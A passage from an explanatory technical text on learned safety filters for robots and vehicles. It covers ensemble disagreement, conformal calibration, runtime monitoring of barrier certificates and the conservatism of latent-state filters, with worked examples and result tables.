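where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero, so randomness that the networks agree on does not count. If they predict narrow distributions in different places, the average is much wider than its parts and $u$ is large.

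The safety margin then becomes

$$\tilde m = \min\{m,\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

with $\kappa$ a positive constant. The margin is negative when the state is a known failure or the disagreement exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. Training uses the same kind of recursion as the rollout methods, so the function is also negative at states from which the robot cannot avoid such a transition.

Conformal prediction sets $\epsilon$ from held-out trajectories, which limits how often the filter rejects familiar transitions but not how many dangerous unfamiliar ones it accepts. In a test with a car whose true safe set is known, the filter was trained on data containing no failures. After calibration, it classified 5% of the unsafe states as safe and 7% of the safe states as unsafe. These results depend heavily on the calibration, since raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states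 classified as safe to 57%.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. The table gives percentages over 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter avoids | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Anything unlike successful runs | 71 | 28 | 1 | 13.5 |
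| Known failures and disagreement | 72 | 20 | 8 | 37.7 |
| Known failures and total predicted variance | 54 | 18 | 28 | 50.9 |

Labelled failures and disagreement together clearly work better than familiarity alone, which supports keeping the two kinds of danger separate when recorded failures exist. But the filter replaces more than a third of the actions, and one run in five still fails. The last row shows why the method subtracts shared randomness. Without that step, the filter prevents slightly more failures but leaves 28% of the tasks unfinished.

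### When the models agree and are wrong

The method's developers concede that predictions can be wrong even for familiar transitions. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this weakness in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low everywhere because they had all learned the old speed. The disagreement-based filter let the car collide, as did two other filters that use the same world model.

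Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. It records the errors and draws a ball around the next predicted latent state, with a radius that covers most of the recorded errors. It then uses the lowest safety value in the ball. The radius grows after the filter underestimates an error and can shrink while predictions are good. The errors rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle in time.

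Cao and Bansal's theorem limits the share of time steps at which the error exceeds the ball's radius, not the chance of a collision. They cap the radius because the ball can contain latent states that correspond to no real scene.

The method works when model errors appear before the system is in danger. It is less suited to the brake pedal example, because the model is exactly right as long as the car brakes at less than 5 m/s². The radius can shrink while the model's predictions are accurate, and the first error appears only when the filter commands harder braking. With $\alpha(h) = h$, and if the ball adds no margin, a car still moving faster than 10 m/s at that moment no longer has room to stop.

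### Testing a barrier while the machine runs

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, check the barrier condition itself during operation, for systems with random disturbances and a fixed controller. In the sign convention used here, $h$ must be at most 1 everywhere and at most 0 outside the permitted region, and its expected value at the next step must be no lower than its current value. If these conditions hold, a system that starts at $h = 0.98$ has at most a 2% chance of ever leaving the permitted region.

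A single fall in $h$ proves nothing, because disturbances cause falls even when the certificate is valid. The monitor therefore places a series of bets that $h$ will fall. It starts with $M_0 = 1$ and updates

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[h(x_t) - h(x_{t+1})]\big).$$

The stake $\lambda_t \ge 0$ may depend only on what has already happened, and it is capped so that $M$ never goes negative. If the certificate is valid, $M$ does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm the moment $M$ reaches 20, without fixing in advance how long the test will last.

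Betting the maximum at every step makes $M$ equal to the current value of $1-h$ divided by its starting value. Suppose $1-h$ starts at 0.1, falls to 0.01 and then climbs to 0.3. $M$ ends at only 3 because the early losses offset much of the gain from the later deterioration. Waiting to bet until the climb began could bring $M$ to 30. Cao and colleagues come close to that strategy by basing the stake on recent changes and betting nothing while $h$ is mostly rising.

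On a system with a valid certificate and a limit of 5%, false alarms occurred in at most 0.9% of runs from any tested starting state. On a system with an invalid certificate, 42.9% of a million runs left the permitted region. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%.

They also monitored a robot arm whose learned controller follows camera images and written instructions. They introduced six faults, such as rotating its movement commands by 90° or pushing the hand with a constant force. Of 180 faulty runs, 83 left the permitted workspace, but only 19 did when the arm locked its joints at the alarm. No fault-free run triggered an alarm.

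This result used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which weakens the guarantee by raising the limit on false alarms from a nominal 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 of the faulty runs. In some runs it was outside within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger the alarm.

An alarm means that the barrier condition has probably failed, but the system may still be safe. On one test system, 47% of runs triggered an alarm and none became unsafe. A machine can also approach failure without breaking the condition. Stopping at the alarm works for an arm that can lock its joints almost at once, but a car at 20 m/s still needs 40 m to stop. Monitoring is most useful for collecting evidence against a certificate over many runs and then retraining the certificate. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct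 the arm's controller, only one of 180 faulty runs left the workspace.

### What caution costs when states look alike

All these methods make a filter more cautious where its model may be wrong, so it also refuses some safe actions. Some of those refusals are unavoidable when the filter's input does not separate safe states from unsafe ones. Suppose the car's filter receives the distance but not the speed. At 20 m, it has to treat a safe car at 5 m/s the same as an unsafe one at 18 m/s. To reject every unsafe state with $d$ up to 100 m and $v$ up to 30 m/s, it has to reject everything closer than 90 m, which includes about 86% of the safe states in this range.

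Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this conservatism from labelled data in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group similar recorded pairs of latent state and action into cells. An action is a hazard if it leads to a failure that the backup controller cannot prevent. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazard.

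A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject a hazard only by rejecting its whole cell. To accept no recorded hazard, it must therefore reject at least the overlap, and it achieves that minimum by rejecting exactly the cells that contain recorded hazards. The minimum depends on cell size, and a filter that can make different decisions within a cell may reject less.

Mootz and colleagues tested three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block sits in a random position that only the camera shows. In the first design, a classifier works from the planner's latent state. In the second, the safety labels also help to train the world model. The third adds a separate network that turns the images into a latent state and is trained only on the safety labels. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of hazards, so the designs differ mainly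 in what they refuse. The table gives percentages.

| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepts | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97 | 30.2 | 15.3 | 39 |
| Trained with safety labels added | 94–96 | 31.8 | 11.6 | 32 |
| Separate safety network | 44–46 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 72 |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all its episodes ended in a collision with a wall or the block, compared with 7% with the separate network.

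To find out why the first two designs refuse so much, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state gave the same output for both scenes in every pair. The block was visible in the images, but the latent state no longer represented it. The separate network's filter was correct for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

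The pairs also explain how a filter can accept only 2% of hazards overall but 15% of those the block causes. The 2% is an average over all hazards, so good performance near the walls can hide poor performance near the block.

Some of the difference in refusals comes from how easily a classifier can learn from each input, not just from lost information. The same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it had the simulator's full state, including the block's position, which is more than it refused with the separate network.

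Tightening the limit to accept only 0.2% of hazards raised the share of safe actions refused to 28.0% with the separate network and 66.8% with the planner's latent state. At a looser limit of 20%, the three designs refused about the same share. All these figures come from one maze and one world model.

### Measuring errors where the filter goes

The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the recorded data. Mootz and colleagues leave to future work the actions a planner proposes, which are the ones a filter has to judge in use. Other published error rates have a similar gap. For instance, VertexCBF's false-safe rates cover states from across the state space rather than those a filtered controller reaches.

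An experiment could measure the false-safe rate on those states directly. Researchers would fix the function, the dynamics model and every threshold, then run the filtered system from new starting states. They would use several controllers, including one not used in training and one trained to cause failures despite the filter. From each run they would save a sample of the states at which $h$ was non-negative, then restart the system from each saved state and try many sequences of controls. A state would count as false-safe if none of the sequences avoided failure. The restarts need a trusted simulator separate from the learned model, or an error like the one about the brakes would go undetected.

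Running the same search on held-out training states gives a baseline rate. For the car with $h = d - v$, this rate is zero, because every recorded driver could stop in time. In the filtered run towards the wall, states were saved at equal time intervals from 105 m onwards. In about a third of those where $h$ is non-negative, the car can no longer avoid hitting the wall.

If the two rates are similar for a real learned filter, held-out data was an adequate test for that system and those controllers. If the rate on reached states is much higher, the researchers could retrain $h$ using the simulator's equations instead of the learned model. If the gap then disappears, that would suggest the learned dynamics model caused it; otherwise, the likely cause would be how $h$ extrapolates.
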